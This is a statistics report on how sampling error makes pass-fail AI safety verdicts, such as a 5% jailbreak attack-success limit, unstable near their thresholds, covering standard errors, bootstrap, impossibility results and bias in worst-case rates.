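# Statistical inference for pass-fail AI safety metrics near their decision thresholds

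## Where thresholds enter a safety evaluation

A safety evaluation tests how often, or how well, an AI model does something its developer wants to prevent, such as explaining how to culture a dangerous pathogen. Many of these tests end in a pass or a fail, which the evaluator decides by comparing a measured rate or score with a fixed threshold, τ. For example, the *Risk Management Framework* (2025) of xAI, which develops the Grok models, allowed a model to be deployed only if it answered fewer than 1 in 20 restricted biology and chemistry queries. xAI's *Frontier Artificial Intelligence Framework* (2025) kept that figure in December, but the next version, *Frontier Artificial Intelligence Framework* (2026), replaced it with unspecified thresholds, safety margins and an overall judgment of the evidence. MLCommons, an industry consortium that runs the AILuminate safety benchmark, reserves its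 top grade for systems with fewer than 0.1% violating responses.

Standard statistical methods handle the sampling error in a measured rate well. A verdict is different because it jumps from pass to fail at a single point, the threshold τ. When the true rate is close to τ, the standard errors, bias corrections and resampling methods that work for the rate can be unreliable for the verdict and for several related quantities that involve a threshold. Most of the theory comes from econometrics and mathematical statistics, where researchers have long studied non-smooth functions of unknown parameters.

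### What an attack success rate estimates

This report uses the same example throughout. A jailbreak is a prompt written to get a model to produce something it would otherwise refuse. A developer decides that its model passes if the attack success rate is at most 5%, and tests it on 400 independent jailbreak prompts, with one response to each. A judge (the person, program or model that labels the responses) marks 18 of the 400 as successes. The observed attack success rate is 18/400, or 4.5%, so the model passes if we compare that rate directly with the 5% threshold.

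That 4.5% describes 400 particular responses, but the developer presumably cares about how the model will respond to prompts nobody has tried yet. The unknown quantity that the evaluation is meant to measure is the estimand, and the attack success rate is an estimate of it. Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026) argue in *Comparison requires valid measurement* that an estimand for jailbreaking must specify a criterion for which responses count as undesirable, a distribution of harmful requests from which the test requests are drawn, and the conditions of the attack, including the method and the attacker's resources. The judge only stands in for the criterion, but we assume for now that it makes no mistakes.

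The conditions matter because the attack success rate usually counts the goals an attacker achieves, not the attempts that succeed. If the attacker gets K independent tries at a request and each works with probability p, the chance of at least one success is 1 − (1 − p)^K. A model that yields to every request 5% of the time is exactly at the limit when the attacker has one try, but its rate rises to about 40% with ten tries. Chouldechova and colleagues found published comparisons that mix single-try and multiple-try rates. One earlier study compared a rate of 89% for its own method, which took the best of 392 responses, with 31% for a rival that got a single response per request.

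A limit can leave unclear which quantity it applies to. AI Lab Watch's *xAI's new safety framework is dreadful*, a critical newsletter post, pointed out that xAI had not specified whether its 1-in-20 limit applied with or without jailbreaks. The rates with and without jailbreaks are different estimands, and no amount of data can settle which one the limit refers to.

### Standard errors, intervals and the bootstrap

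Write p for the true success rate and p̂ for the sample proportion, the number of successes divided by the number of prompts n. If the developer could repeat the test with fresh prompts, p̂ would come out a little different each time. The standard error is the typical size of that error, and for a proportion from independent trials it is

√(p(1 − p)/n).

With p = 5% and n = 400, the standard error is 1.09 percentage points. The evaluator doesn't know p, so they use the observed rate, p̂ = 4.5%, which gives 1.04 points. The difference is too small to matter here.

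The textbook 95% confidence interval runs 1.96 standard errors either side of the estimate, which for 18 successes in 400 is about 2.5% to 6.5%. The "95%" means that over many repetitions of the test, 95% of the intervals should contain the true value. The share that do is called the coverage, and it can fall below 95%. In *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025) simulated tests with known true accuracies, spread evenly between 0 and 1, and found that with 100 questions the textbook interval had coverage of 92.5%. Other intervals do better on small samples.

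The bootstrap gets at the same sampling error by computation, without a formula. For the running example it goes like this:

1. Draw 400 outcomes at random from the 400 observed ones, putting each back after drawing it, so that some appear twice or more and others not at all.
2. Compute the success rate in this artificial sample.
3. Repeat the first two steps thousands of times, and take the range that holds the middle 95% of the results as the interval.

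For a plain proportion, the bootstrap gives nearly the same answer as the formula. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, therefore considers the bootstrap unnecessary for average scores on large tests, unless the sampling scheme or the estimator is complicated. Its appeal is that the same procedure can be applied to almost any summary an evaluator chooses in step 2, including those with no known formula, although this does not guarantee that the answer is correct.

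The observed 4.5% is about half a standard error below the limit. This report calls a result "near the threshold" if it is within about two standard errors of the limit, which with 400 prompts means from 2.8% to 7.2%. This range narrows slowly as the test grows, and with 40,000 prompts it would still run from about 4.8% to 5.2%.

### Four places for a threshold

The limit on the overall rate is the most visible threshold in a safety evaluation, but it is often not the only one.

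Many judges give each response a numerical score, and evaluators must choose which scores count as a successful attack. *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks* (Nguyen, Menon and colleagues, 2026) compared eight jailbreak methods using two such judges and counted any score above 0.5 as a success. One judge followed the published StrongREJECT instructions, under which a refusal scores zero and any other response is rated from 1 to 5 for how specific it is (s) and how convincing it is (c). The score is (s + c − 2)/8. Two ratings of 3 give exactly 0.5, which counts as a failure, while a 3 and a 4 give 0.625, which counts as a success. Success rates depended heavily on the judge. Attacks that translated the request into a language with little training data succeeded 2.7% of the time by this judge and 62.7% by a fine-tuned classifier with the same threshold. A crude rule that counted any response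 without a stock refusal phrase as a success gave 96.0%.

An evaluator can instead set a threshold on each prompt's probability of success, θ. Language models usually generate text with some randomness, so the same prompt may succeed on one run and fail on the next. Kher, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Sequential Bayesian Evaluation of Large Language Model Behavior*, count the prompts in a fixed set whose θ exceeds a chosen value. They tried this on 27 questions from GAIA, a test of AI agents that search the web. The agent answered 17 correctly in a single run, but after repeated runs, the most likely number of questions with θ above 90% was only 6.

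In the running example, the threshold applies to the rate over the whole test, as it did in xAI's rule. MLCommons defines its lower grades relative to a reference system's rate. "Fair" means more than 1.5 times as many violating responses as the reference system, and "Poor" means more than 3 times as many. Because the reference system's rate is also measured, the limit itself has sampling error.

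Finally, a threshold can apply to the largest of several rates. MLCommons' *Benchmark for general-purpose AI chat model* describes a grade for each hazard category and an overall grade. A developer who wants every category below 5% is in effect comparing the highest category rate with τ. If the 400 prompts were split into ten categories of 40, each category's rate would have a standard error of 3.4 points at a true rate of 5%. With this much noise, the largest of the ten measured rates tends to exceed the largest true rate.

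### Observed scores and estimated quantities

These thresholds look alike on paper, and statistically they are not. What separates them is whether the evaluator knows the number being compared.

A judge's score for a response is data. Nobody is uncertain whether 0.625 exceeds 0.5. If the evaluator fixed the threshold c in advance, applying it to 400 scores produces 400 zeros and ones, and their average,

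p̂ = (1/n) Σ 1{Sᵢ > c},

is an ordinary sample proportion. (Sᵢ is the score of response i, and 1{·} equals 1 when the condition in braces holds and 0 otherwise.) Everything in the previous pages about standard errors and bootstraps applies to it unchanged. This remains true even if the scores crowd around 0.5, although the result will then depend heavily on the choice of c and on the judge's errors. Counting a goal as met when any of ten responses succeeds is harmless in the same way. It takes a maximum, but over observed labels, and the result is again one zero or one per goal. The condition "in advance" does need to hold. An evaluator who picks c after looking at the scores has turned the threshold itself into an estimate.

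The evaluator doesn't know the true success probability of a prompt, the rate over the whole test, or the rate in each category. For any of these quantities p and its threshold τ, the evaluator wants 1{p ≤ τ} but can compute only 1{p̂ ≤ τ}, where p̂ is an estimate of p. A small error in p̂ can change the result only if p is close to τ.

A count of prompts that clear a threshold can be wrong when each prompt is run only a few times. Suppose an evaluator runs each prompt ten times and counts those with an observed pass rate above 0.9, which means ten passes out of ten. A prompt with a true pass rate of 0.85 should not count, yet it passes all ten runs about 20% of the time. A prompt with a true pass rate of 0.95 should count, but does so only about 60% of the time. These two kinds of error cancel only by chance. Adding similar prompts does not remove the imbalance, because the same errors recur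 in the same proportions, so the evaluator needs more runs of each prompt.

Summaries built from such probabilities are usually estimated by substituting the observed frequencies and bootstrapping the result. *Variance-adaptive confidence regions for fixed-benchmark binomial mixtures, with application to LLM evaluation* (Ye, 2026) tested this shortcut in 135 simulated settings, and the intervals fell short of their stated coverage in 41 of them.

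### Fixed or sampled test items

The standard error of 1.09 points depends on whether the 400 prompts are treated as the whole population of interest or as a sample from a much larger one, which evaluation reports often leave unstated. Miller treats test questions as random draws from an unseen "super-population". *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models* (Keller, Kwegyir-Aggrey and colleagues, 2026), published by the US standards institute NIST, allows for both views. NIST's announcement, *New Report*, defines benchmark accuracy as performance on the questions in the test and generalized accuracy as performance across the wider universe of similar questions.

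The choice changes the standard error because the result varies for two reasons. A different draw of prompts might contain more easy targets, and the same prompts might come out differently on a second run. Zhou, Wen and colleagues (2026), in *How Much Can Repeated Running Buy?*, write the variance of the average score, with n items run R times each, as

(σ_b² + μ_w/R)/n for sampled items, and μ_w/(nR) for fixed ones.

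Here σ_b² is the variance of the success probabilities across items, and μ_w is the average of θ(1 − θ), the variance within an item. Fixing the items removes the first term, because a repeat of the test would use the same prompts. In Ye's extreme case, the model always succeeds on half the problems and always fails on the other half, so the score on a fixed set has no sampling error.

In the running example, a true rate of 5% can arise in different ways. The table gives the standard error, in percentage points, for three of them.

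| How the 5% arises | Fixed prompts, 1 run | Sampled prompts, 1 run | Fixed prompts, 5 runs | Sampled prompts, 5 runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Every prompt works 5% of the time | 1.09 | 1.09 | 0.49 | 0.49 |
| One prompt in 10 works half the time, the rest never | 0.79 | 1.09 | 0.35 | 0.83 |
| One prompt in 20 always works, the rest never | 0 | 1.09 | 0 | 1.09 |

When prompts are sampled and each is run once, the standard error is 1.09 points for every mixture, so the simple formula is safe. An evaluator who runs each prompt five times and mistakenly treats the 2,000 responses as independent trials gets 0.49 points in every row. In the middle row, that figure is too small for new prompts and too large for the fixed set.

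Zhou and colleagues measured the same two errors on real data by running 16 models five times each on 99 recent programming problems. For the median model, the pooled interval was 2.05 times too narrow for inference about new problems and 1.96 times too wide for inference about those 99. The cause was polarisation, with about 80% of problems, on average across the models, coming out the same way on all five runs. The direction of both errors should carry over to jailbreaks, but the factor of two need not, because it comes from one coding benchmark at a low sampling temperature (the setting that controls how random a model's output is).

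Treating the prompts as fixed suits a comparison of two versions of a model on the same prompts, or an audit of a closed list. A pass-fail limit on jailbreaks is usually a claim about deployment, where attackers will use prompts outside the developer's set of 400, so it is more natural to treat the prompts as a random sample. This is an idealisation, since hardly anyone draws jailbreak prompts at random from a defined population.

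Independence is the idealised assumption most likely to fail. Test items often come in families, such as several questions about one passage of text, and Miller found that allowing for this roughly tripled the standard error on one reading-comprehension test. Suppose the 400 prompts were really 40 jailbreak templates with ten variants each, and all ten variants always succeeded or failed together. The developer would then have only 40 independent observations, and the standard error at a true rate of 5% would be 3.4 points instead of 1.1. With a standard error that large, even an observed rate of zero would lie within two standard errors of the limit.

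## Why a verdict becomes unstable near its threshold

The model in the running example passed with 18 successes in 400 prompts. Another 400 prompts might have produced 21, and the same model would have failed. The chance of this depends on θ, the true value being compared with τ. In this example, θ is the success rate over the whole population of prompts (the p of the standard-error formula).

### The verdict function

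The correct verdict is a function of θ that takes only two values, 1 for a pass and 0 for a fail:

v(θ) = 1{θ ≤ τ}.

The graph is flat on both sides of τ, so its slope is zero everywhere except at τ. A step of size t to the right from τ changes the value by −1, so the average slope over that step is −1/t, which grows without bound in magnitude as t shrinks to zero. The function therefore has no derivative at τ.

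The delta method, the usual way to get a standard error for a function of an estimate, multiplies the standard error of θ̂ by the slope of the function. The verdict's slope is zero at every θ except τ, where it is undefined, so the method gives a standard error of zero away from τ and no answer at τ. But the verdict's actual standard deviation over repeated tests is √(q(1 − q)), where q is the probability that the model passes. At the threshold, q is about one half, so the standard deviation is about 0.5, which is the largest possible for a quantity that is always 0 or 1, and adding prompts doesn't reduce it.

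Bias correction doesn't help either. With 400 independent prompts, the long-run average of anything computed from the number of successes is a polynomial in θ, and polynomials have no jumps. So no formula applied to the count can average exactly 1 for every rate up to 5% and exactly 0 for every rate above it. Hirano and Porter proved a more general result for normally distributed data in *Impossibility Results for Nondifferentiable Functionals* (2009), showing that a target that isn't continuously differentiable everywhere has no unbiased estimator.

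### How often a borderline model passes

In a large test, θ̂ is roughly normal, with mean θ and standard error σ/√n, where σ = √(θ(1 − θ)) for a proportion. The model passes if θ̂ ≤ τ, so

q ≈ Φ((τ − θ)/(σ/√n)),

where Φ(z) is the probability that a standard normal variable is at most z. Now write the true rate as θ = τ + h/√n, so that h measures the distance from the limit on the scale of the sampling error. Substituting this gives

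q → Φ(−h/σ).

The limiting pass probability does not depend on the sample size. A model exactly at the threshold has h = 0, so its pass probability approaches one half as the developer adds prompts.

Letting θ drift towards τ as n grows keeps the problem equally hard at every sample size. The drift is a mathematical device, since the model doesn't change when someone writes more prompts. If θ stayed fixed, the pass probability would approach 0 or 1 as n grows for every rate except τ, which is a poor description of a test with 400 prompts.

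The table gives exact binomial results for the running example, where the model passes with 20 successes or fewer. The last column is the probability that two independent tests of the same model give different verdicts.

| True rate | Pass probability (exact) | Approximation Φ(−h/σ) | Two tests disagree |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3% | 99% | 97% | 2% |
| 4% | 87% | 82% | 22% |
| 5% | 56% | 50% | 49% |
| 6% | 23% | 18% | 36% |
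| 7% | 7% | 3% | 12% |

A model whose true rate is one percentage point over the limit still passes almost a quarter of the time. The exact figures are higher than the approximation mainly because a count of exactly 20 is a pass, and at a true rate of 5% that count has a 9% probability. If the rule required a rate strictly below 5%, as xAI's "fewer than 1 in 20" did, the pass probability at 5% would be 47% instead of 56%. The gap between the exact and approximate figures shrinks as the test grows. With 40,000 prompts, a model at 5% passes 50.6% of the time. A model at 4% passes almost every time, but a model at 4.9% still fails about one test in six.

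These figures assume a fresh sample of prompts for each test. Verdicts on a fixed set usually flip less often.

### Two rates that no procedure can reliably separate

Even a better rule than comparing θ̂ with τ would not avoid these errors. Statisticians can show this with a short argument called Le Cam's two-point method.

Suppose someone tells the evaluator that the true rate is either 4%, which should pass, or 6%, which should fail. This hint can only make the task easier. Whatever procedure the evaluator uses, it passes some possible data sets and fails the rest. Call the set of data sets that pass A, and write P₄(A) and P₆(A) for its probability under the two rates. The procedure wrongly fails the 4% model with probability 1 − P₄(A) and wrongly passes the 6% model with probability P₆(A). These add up to

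1 − [P₄(A) − P₆(A)].

The bracket can't exceed the total variation distance (TV) between the two distributions of the data, which is the largest difference between the probabilities they give to any one event. At least one of the two errors must therefore be (1 − TV)/2 or more. Kazemi and Jog (2026), in *Tight Information Complexity of the Coin Problem in the Broadcast Model*, use the same expression for the error in telling apart two equally likely coins with different biases.

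For 400 prompts and true rates of 4% and 6%, the total variation distance is 0.644, so no procedure can keep both error rates below 17.8%. Comparing the observed rate with 5% gives error rates of 12.7% and 23.5%. Their average is 18.1%, which another method could lower by at most about 0.3 percentage points. For true rates of 4.5% and 5.5%, the bound is about 32%, and it approaches 50% as the two rates approach the 5% limit.

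The same calculation shows why the critical gap is of order 1/√n. The Kullback–Leibler divergence measures how strongly the data favour one distribution over another. Between two candidate rates, τ − h/√n and τ + h/√n, it is about 2h²/(nσ²) for a single response. Divergences of independent responses add up, so the whole test has a divergence of about 2h²/σ². Pinsker's inequality, which Scarlett lists in *Lower Bounds for Estimation and Learning*, bounds TV by the square root of half the divergence, which here is about h/σ. One of the errors is therefore at least about (1 − h/σ)/2 at any sample size. *Le Cam's two-point method*, lecture slides by Han (2021), gives the general recipe of choosing two points that require different answers but whose total divergence stays bounded as the data grow.

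The argument has several premises, and some are easier to give up than others.

The argument applies only when the evaluator must return a pass or a fail for every data set. An evaluator who may also answer "inconclusive" can avoid most wrong verdicts, but will leave many borderline models undecided. The argument also concerns errors on both sides of the limit, so it does not rule out a procedure that never passes a bad model because it fails every model. It also assumes that the evaluator has only the test data. Other good evidence, such as extensive tests of a nearly identical model, could make one of the two rates much more plausible from the start.

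The responses must also be independent, and the verdict is usually less reliable when they aren't. If the 400 prompts amounted to only 40 independent ones, as with the templates described earlier, a model with a true rate of 10%, twice the limit, would pass 22% of the time.

The most disputable premise is that all wrong verdicts are equally bad. A developer may reasonably care much less about passing a model at 5.1% than one at 10%. Han's version of the theorem allows for this because it works with any measure of loss. If the harm of a wrong pass is proportional to how far θ exceeds the limit, the expected harm in the running example is at most the harm of exceeding the limit by about 0.24 percentage points, and it shrinks like 1/√n. So the unavoidable errors are frequent but individually small, provided that harm rises gradually with the rate. This is less reassuring when the verdict itself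 has large consequences, such as the release or delay of a model.

A large enough test can still separate two fixed rates. For 4% and 6%, the smallest achievable error falls from 17.8% with 400 prompts to about 3% with 1,600 and about 0.01% with 6,400. In general, when two distributions are equally likely beforehand, the number of samples needed to reach an error of δ is proportional to log(1/δ) divided by the squared Hellinger distance between them (Pensia, Jog and Loh, 2024, *The Sample Complexity of Simple Binary Hypothesis Testing*). The error therefore falls exponentially with the number of samples. For two rates close together, the squared distance is proportional to the square of the gap, so a gap half as large requires about four times as many prompts for the same error.

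As the sample grows, the test thus eventually gives the right verdict for any rate other than τ, but at any fixed sample size it will often misclassify rates close enough to τ.

### Evidence from manufacturing

How much this matters depends on how often true values fall close to their limits. Manufacturers face a similar problem and have some data on it. Engineers often approve a production process if its capability index, C_pk, is at least 1.33. The index is the distance from the process mean to the nearer specification limit, divided by three standard deviations, so higher is better. Engineers typically estimate the index from only 20 to 50 measurements.

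Jiang and Yang (2026), in *Finite-Sample Decision Instability in Threshold-Based Process Capability Approval*, derived the same local pass probability for this rule, with the sign of h reversed because high values pass. They also simulated the rule by repeatedly drawing normal samples for each combination of true capability and sample size, computing the index and recording the decision. With 32 measurements, the index has a standard error of about 0.18. When the true capability was within about 0.05 of the threshold, more than 30% of the decisions were wrong. When they measured distance from the threshold in standard errors, the curves for different sample sizes nearly coincided.

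The simulations don't quite match the theorem, because they used perfectly centred processes, which the theorem excludes. For these processes, the index is the smaller of two equal distances and so has a kink (an abrupt change of slope). A companion paper, Jiang and Yang's *Risk-Calibrated Process Capability Approval with Finite Samples* (2026), reports an average loss of 4.02 for a process exactly at the limit when each approval incurs a loss of 10, which implies approval about 40% of the time, not 50%. The decision is still close to a coin toss, but the exact figure of one half depends on a smooth estimate.

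A real dataset of 880 product dimensions, each measured 32 times, is more useful evidence here. Jiang and Yang found that 40 dimensions (4.5%) had an estimated index within 0.10 of the 1.33 threshold, and 100 (11.4%) were within 0.29, or about 1.6 standard errors. They then resampled each dimension's measurements 5,000 times and counted how often the decision changed. It essentially never changed for the median dimension, but for 7.8% of dimensions the less common decision appeared in more than a fifth of the resamples. These frequencies are only a rough guide because resampling has its own problems at a threshold.

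In the companion paper, which uses the same data, 65 of the 396 dimensions that passed the simple comparison no longer passed when Jiang and Yang required roughly 95% confidence that the true index was above 1.33. About one in six approvals was therefore too close to the limit to be secure. The paper also points out that the median index among the approximately normal dimensions was 1.325. This is weaker evidence of instability than it looks, because the values were so spread out that only 4.3% of those dimensions were within 0.10 of the threshold.

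It is also hard to tell from a single sample how unstable a decision is. In *A Hybrid Statistical Learning Framework for Capability-Based Decision Support in Manufacturing*, Jiang and Yang (2026) simulated 320 processes and drew 250 fresh datasets from each to find how often it would really fail. They compared this with the failure probability estimated from one dataset using the normal formula. The average calibration error was 0.041 overall and 0.067 near the threshold, where an accurate figure would be most useful.

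These results cover one kind of product measurement and don't directly show how many AI models are near a safety limit. But there is a plausible reason to expect some clustering near the limit in both fields. Manufacturers have an incentive to spend no more on precision than the specification requires. Similarly, a developer that strengthens its safeguards only until the measured attack success rate drops below 5% will tend to end up with a model close to 5%.

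### The objection from the ordinary confidence interval

A statistician might reply that evaluators create this problem only when they convert the rate θ into a 1 or a 0. The rate itself is an ordinary proportion with a good confidence interval, so on this view the developer should report the interval and ignore the jump.

Nothing unusual happens to the sampling error of θ̂ when θ crosses 5%. The sample proportion is a regular estimator, so its large-sample error distribution stays the same when θ shifts by an amount of order 1/√n. A test of θ against τ also remains valid close to the threshold. Suppose the developer passes the model only if it finds at most 12 successes in 400 prompts, or 3.0%. A model with a true rate of 5% then passes only 3.6% of the time, and models with higher rates pass even less often. The test is uniformly valid, meaning that the risk of a wrong pass is below 5%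 for every rate above the limit, including 5.001%.

By this standard, the 18 observed successes are not enough for a pass. The 95% interval of 2.5% to 6.5% does not support a pass either, because it includes rates on both sides of the limit.

But the stricter rule doesn't make the verdict repeatable. A model with a true rate of 3% now passes 58% of the time, so two independent tests of it disagree almost half the time. A model at 4%, which is within the limit, passes only 19% of the time. The point at which passing and failing are equally likely has moved from about 5% to about 3.2%. Jiang and Yang saw the same shift in their simulations when they required a lower confidence bound, rather than the estimate itself, to reach 1.33. For the running example, a safety margin of k standard errors changes the pass probability to

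Φ(−h/σ − k).

With k = 1.645 this is 5% at the threshold, but it is still one half for a model 1.645 standard errors below it.

By the two-point argument, a margin can't do better because the data look almost the same just on either side of the 5% limit. A rule that passes only 5% of models slightly above the limit must therefore fail about 95% of those slightly below it. Failing a model whose true rate is 4% is correct, though perhaps unwelcome, if a fail means "not shown to be below 5%", but wrong if it means "above 5%".

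Because verdicts can flip between tests, a developer who can test more than once has a better chance of getting a pass. Under the simple comparison with 5%, a model at 6% has a 23% chance of passing one test but a 55% chance of passing at least one of three. The stricter rule reduces this problem but doesn't remove it. A model at exactly 5% has a 3.6% chance of passing one test and about a 10% chance of passing at least one of three. The confidence level covers a single test, so it doesn't describe the risk if the developer reports only the best of several.

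## Excess over a limit and worst-case rates

A pass or fail result doesn't show how far a model is from its limit, so a developer might also report the excess over the limit, max(θ − τ, 0), which is zero for a model within the limit. A developer who tests K attacks, languages or harm categories might report the worst rate, max(θ₁, …, θ_K). Both quantities are continuous, so a small error in a measured rate causes only a small error in the result. But the excess has a kink at the limit, where its slope changes from 0 to 1, and the worst rate has one wherever two or more rates tie for highest. Near a kink, estimates made by putting the measured rates into these formulas are too high on average, and no correction can remove the bias completely.

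### Directional derivatives

A function f of one or more rates is differentiable at θ if a small step h changes it by an amount that is approximately linear in h. Linearity implies that reversing the step reverses the change. Directional differentiability asks only for a slope in each direction separately:

f′(h) = lim [f(θ + th) − f(θ)]/t as t falls to 0.

Fang (2014), in *Optimal Plug-in Estimators of Directionally Differentiable Functionals*, uses a slightly stronger version of directional differentiability that lets the direction vary a little as t shrinks. Under that version, full differentiability adds only the requirement that f′(h) be linear in h.

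For the excess, the directional derivative is

- h if θ > τ,
- 0 if θ < τ,
- max(h, 0) if θ = τ.

At the limit, a small rise in θ increases the excess by the same amount, but a small fall leaves it at zero, so the derivative isn't linear there. For the worst rate, f′(h) is the change in the worst attack's rate if a single attack is worst, and the largest change among the tied attacks if several are. With two attacks tied for worst at 4%, making either one more effective raises the worst rate, but blocking only one doesn't lower it.

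A modified form of the delta method works for such functions. In a large test, √n times the error of f(θ̂) has approximately the distribution of f′(Z), where Z is the normal limit of √n(θ̂ − θ). If f′ is linear, this distribution is normal with mean zero, as usual. At a kink, it is not normal and its mean is not zero.

### Bias in the excess

For a model exactly at its limit, f′(Z) is max(Z, 0), which is zero half the time and otherwise follows a half-normal distribution, the positive half of a bell curve. The mean of max(Z, 0) is σ/√(2π), or about 0.40σ, so the estimated excess is on average about 0.40 standard errors too high.

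In the running example, with 400 prompts and a 5% limit, the bias at the limit is 0.43 percentage points. A model with a true rate of exactly 5% shows no excess in 56% of tests and an average excess of about one percentage point in the rest. The bias shrinks quickly as the true rate moves away from the limit in either direction. It is 0.20 standard errors when the true rate is half a standard error from the limit, 0.08 at one standard error and less than 0.01 at two.

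A bias of 0.43 points hardly matters for one test. It matters more if someone averages the excess over many models or quarterly tests, because averaging reduces the random error but not the bias. If every model had a true rate of exactly 5%, the average reported excess would be about 0.43 points whether there were 20 models or 200.

The ordinary standard error causes more trouble because the usual delta method takes the slope at the measured rate, which is 1 above the limit and 0 below it. Whenever the measured rate is below 5%, the method gives an excess of zero with a standard error of zero. In the normal approximation, the resulting 95% interval covers the true excess 97.5% of the time for a model exactly at the limit, but only about 47.5% of the time for a model barely above it. Coverage is 67% when the true rate is half a standard error above the limit, or roughly 5.5%.

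A developer can get a better interval by taking an ordinary confidence interval for the rate and computing the excess at each end. This works because the excess never falls as θ rises. For 18 successes in 400, the interval of 2.5% to 6.5% for the rate becomes an interval of 0 to 1.5 percentage points for the excess. The new interval covers the true excess at least as often as the original covers the true rate, including at the kink.

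### The worst of ten attacks

The bias is larger for the worst of several rates. Suppose a developer tests ten attacks on 200 separate prompts each and requires every measured rate to be at most 5%. Each attack has a true rate of 4%, so the model is within the limit.

Each measured rate has a standard error of 1.39 percentage points. The largest of ten independent normal errors averages 1.54 standard errors, or 2.1 points, so the expected worst measured rate is about 6.1% (6.2% using the exact binomial distribution). Any one attack has an 82% chance of a measured rate at or below 5%, but the chance that all ten rates are that low is only 14%, so the model fails about six tests in seven.

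The table gives exact results for other sets of attacks, always with 200 prompts per attack and a true worst rate of 4%.

| True rates | Average reported worst rate | Chance of a pass |
|---|---|---|
| One attack at 4% | 4.0% | 82% |
| Two attacks at 4% | 4.8% | 67% |
| One at 4%, nine at 1% | 4.1% | 82% |
| One at 4%, nine at 3% | 5.2% | 57% |
| Ten attacks at 4% | 6.2% | 14% |

With ten attacks, the bias ranges from about 0.1 to 2.2 points, depending on how close the other nine attacks' true rates are to the worst one's. The bias is hard to correct because the developer doesn't know how close they are. Subtracting 2.2 points would be right on average if all ten attacks had the same true rate. If the other nine had rates of 1%, the same correction would lower the average reported rate to about 1.8%, less than half the true value.

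The bias is smaller if the attacks use the same 200 requests and some requests are easier than others, because the measured rates then tend to rise and fall together. It also shrinks as the number of prompts grows. With 2,000 prompts per attack, if all ten attacks have a true rate of 4%, the highest measured rate averages about 4.7%, and the model passes roughly nine times in ten. But the bias shrinks only as fast as the standard error, so for ten attacks with equal true rates it remains 1.54 standard errors at any sample size.

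### Hirano and Porter's theorem

An obvious response is to estimate the bias and subtract it. Hirano and Porter show that this can't fully succeed. Their result for normal data, mentioned earlier, is a step towards a theorem about large samples from many other distributions. The theorem has three premises:

1. The data model is smooth. The probabilities of the possible results change smoothly with the true rates, and the data carry information about every rate. Independent pass-fail responses satisfy this if each true rate is strictly between 0 and 1.
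2. The target has a directional derivative in every direction. The excess and the worst rate both do.
3. The directional derivative, as a function of the direction h, is not continuously differentiable. For the excess at the limit, this derivative is max(h, 0), which has a kink at h = 0. For the worst rate, the premise holds where attacks tie.

An estimator is locally asymptotically unbiased if, when the true rate differs from the kink by h/√n, the limiting distribution of √n times its error has mean zero for every h. No estimator meets this condition. No estimator is regular either, so the limiting distribution must change with h. Both results cover any procedure based on the data, including one that corrects for bias or resamples in several stages. In the version published in 2012, Hirano and Porter also rule out estimators whose probability of falling below the target is a fixed value,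 such as one half, for every h.

The proof for the excess is short. In large samples, estimating the excess near the limit becomes equivalent to a simpler problem, in which the evaluator sees a single normal observation Z with unknown mean h and known variance σ², and has to estimate max(h, 0). Any estimator T(Z) has the mean

E[T(Z)] = ∫ T(z) φ_σ(z − h) dz,

where φ_σ is the normal density with standard deviation σ. Changing h slides the bell curve along, which changes this weighted average smoothly even if T itself has jumps. An unbiased estimator would need the average to equal max(h, 0) for every h, but a smooth function can't match one with a kink.

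A similar argument rules out regular estimators. If the error T(Z) − max(h, 0) had the same distribution for every h, its mean would be a constant c, and the mean of T(Z) would be max(h, 0) + c, which also has a kink. Hirano and Porter use characteristic functions instead of means, so their proof covers estimators whose mean doesn't exist.

The large-sample theorem doesn't directly cover the pass-fail verdict, because the verdict jumps at the limit and so has no directional derivative for steps above it. The two-point argument in the previous section covers it instead. The verdict is also harder to estimate than the excess. At the limit, the error in the estimated excess still shrinks like 1/√n, but the estimated verdict remains about equally likely to be pass or fail however large the sample is.

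The theorem matters in practice even though no two attacks have exactly the same success rate and no model is at exactly 5%. For any fixed set of distinct rates, the bias becomes negligible compared with the standard error as n grows. But the theorem covers differences of order 1/√n, which can be large in a realistic test. With 200 prompts, attacks at 3% and 4% are less than one standard error apart. In the table, with one attack at 4% and nine at 3%, the average reported worst rate is 5.2%, above the limit, even though no attacks tie for the highest rate.

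### The cost of reducing bias

A developer can still reduce the bias by estimating it and subtracting the estimate from the measured excess. For a model d standard errors from its limit, the bias of the excess is φ(d) − |d|Φ(−|d|) standard errors, where φ is the standard normal density. The developer could use the measured distance as d.

For a model exactly at the limit, the correction lowers the bias from 0.40 to 0.23 standard errors. Some bias remains because the formula is largest at d = 0 and the measured distance is almost never zero. The standard deviation of the estimate rises from 0.58 to 0.65 standard errors. For models one or two standard errors from the limit, the corrected estimate is slightly too low on average, and some estimates are negative, although a true excess can't be. A second round of correction still leaves a bias of 0.20 standard errors at the limit.

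Trying to remove the remaining bias eventually makes the estimate useless. Doss and Sethuraman (1989), in *The Price of Bias Reduction when there is no Unbiased Estimate*, prove that if a target has no unbiased estimator, any sequence of estimators whose biases tend to zero must have variances that tend to infinity. As Hirano and Porter point out, this happens at every parameter value, so the estimate would also become useless for models far from the limit.

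The reason is roughly that if estimators with bounded variance had bias approaching zero, some of them would converge, in a suitable sense, to an unbiased estimator. With 400 pass-fail responses, the bias can't even become arbitrarily small at every rate, because the mean of any estimator is then a polynomial of degree at most 400, as noted earlier, and a limit of such polynomials is another one.

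Since unbiased estimation is impossible here, Fang compares estimators by their worst expected loss in a small neighbourhood of the true value. He allows the evaluator to shift the measured rates before applying the function. For the excess under squared error, the best shift is zero, because the uncorrected excess never has a larger mean squared error than the measured rate itself, and any shift would increase the error for models well above the limit. For the worst of ten rates, however, a modest downward shift reduces the worst-case error. When all ten tie, the mean squared error of the plain maximum is about 2.7 times that of a single measured rate.

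Bias correction is probably not worth the trouble when estimating the excess over a limit, and the transformed interval is more useful there. The bias is too large to ignore when estimating the worst-case rate across many attacks.

### Inference on winners

Andrews, Kitagawa and McCloskey (2018), in *Inference on Winners*, avoid part of the problem by estimating a different quantity, the true value of whichever option did best in the data. Here, that is the true success rate of the attack with the highest measured rate. It can be lower than the true worst rate, because another attack may have a higher true rate.

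The ordinary interval fails for this quantity too. If K independent attacks are equally effective, the highest measured rate is within 1.96 standard errors of the true rate with probability close to 0.975^K when K is large, which is 78% for ten attacks and 28% for fifty. In simulations by Andrews and colleagues, the interval's coverage was reasonable with two options but much lower with 10 or 50, unless one option was clearly ahead.

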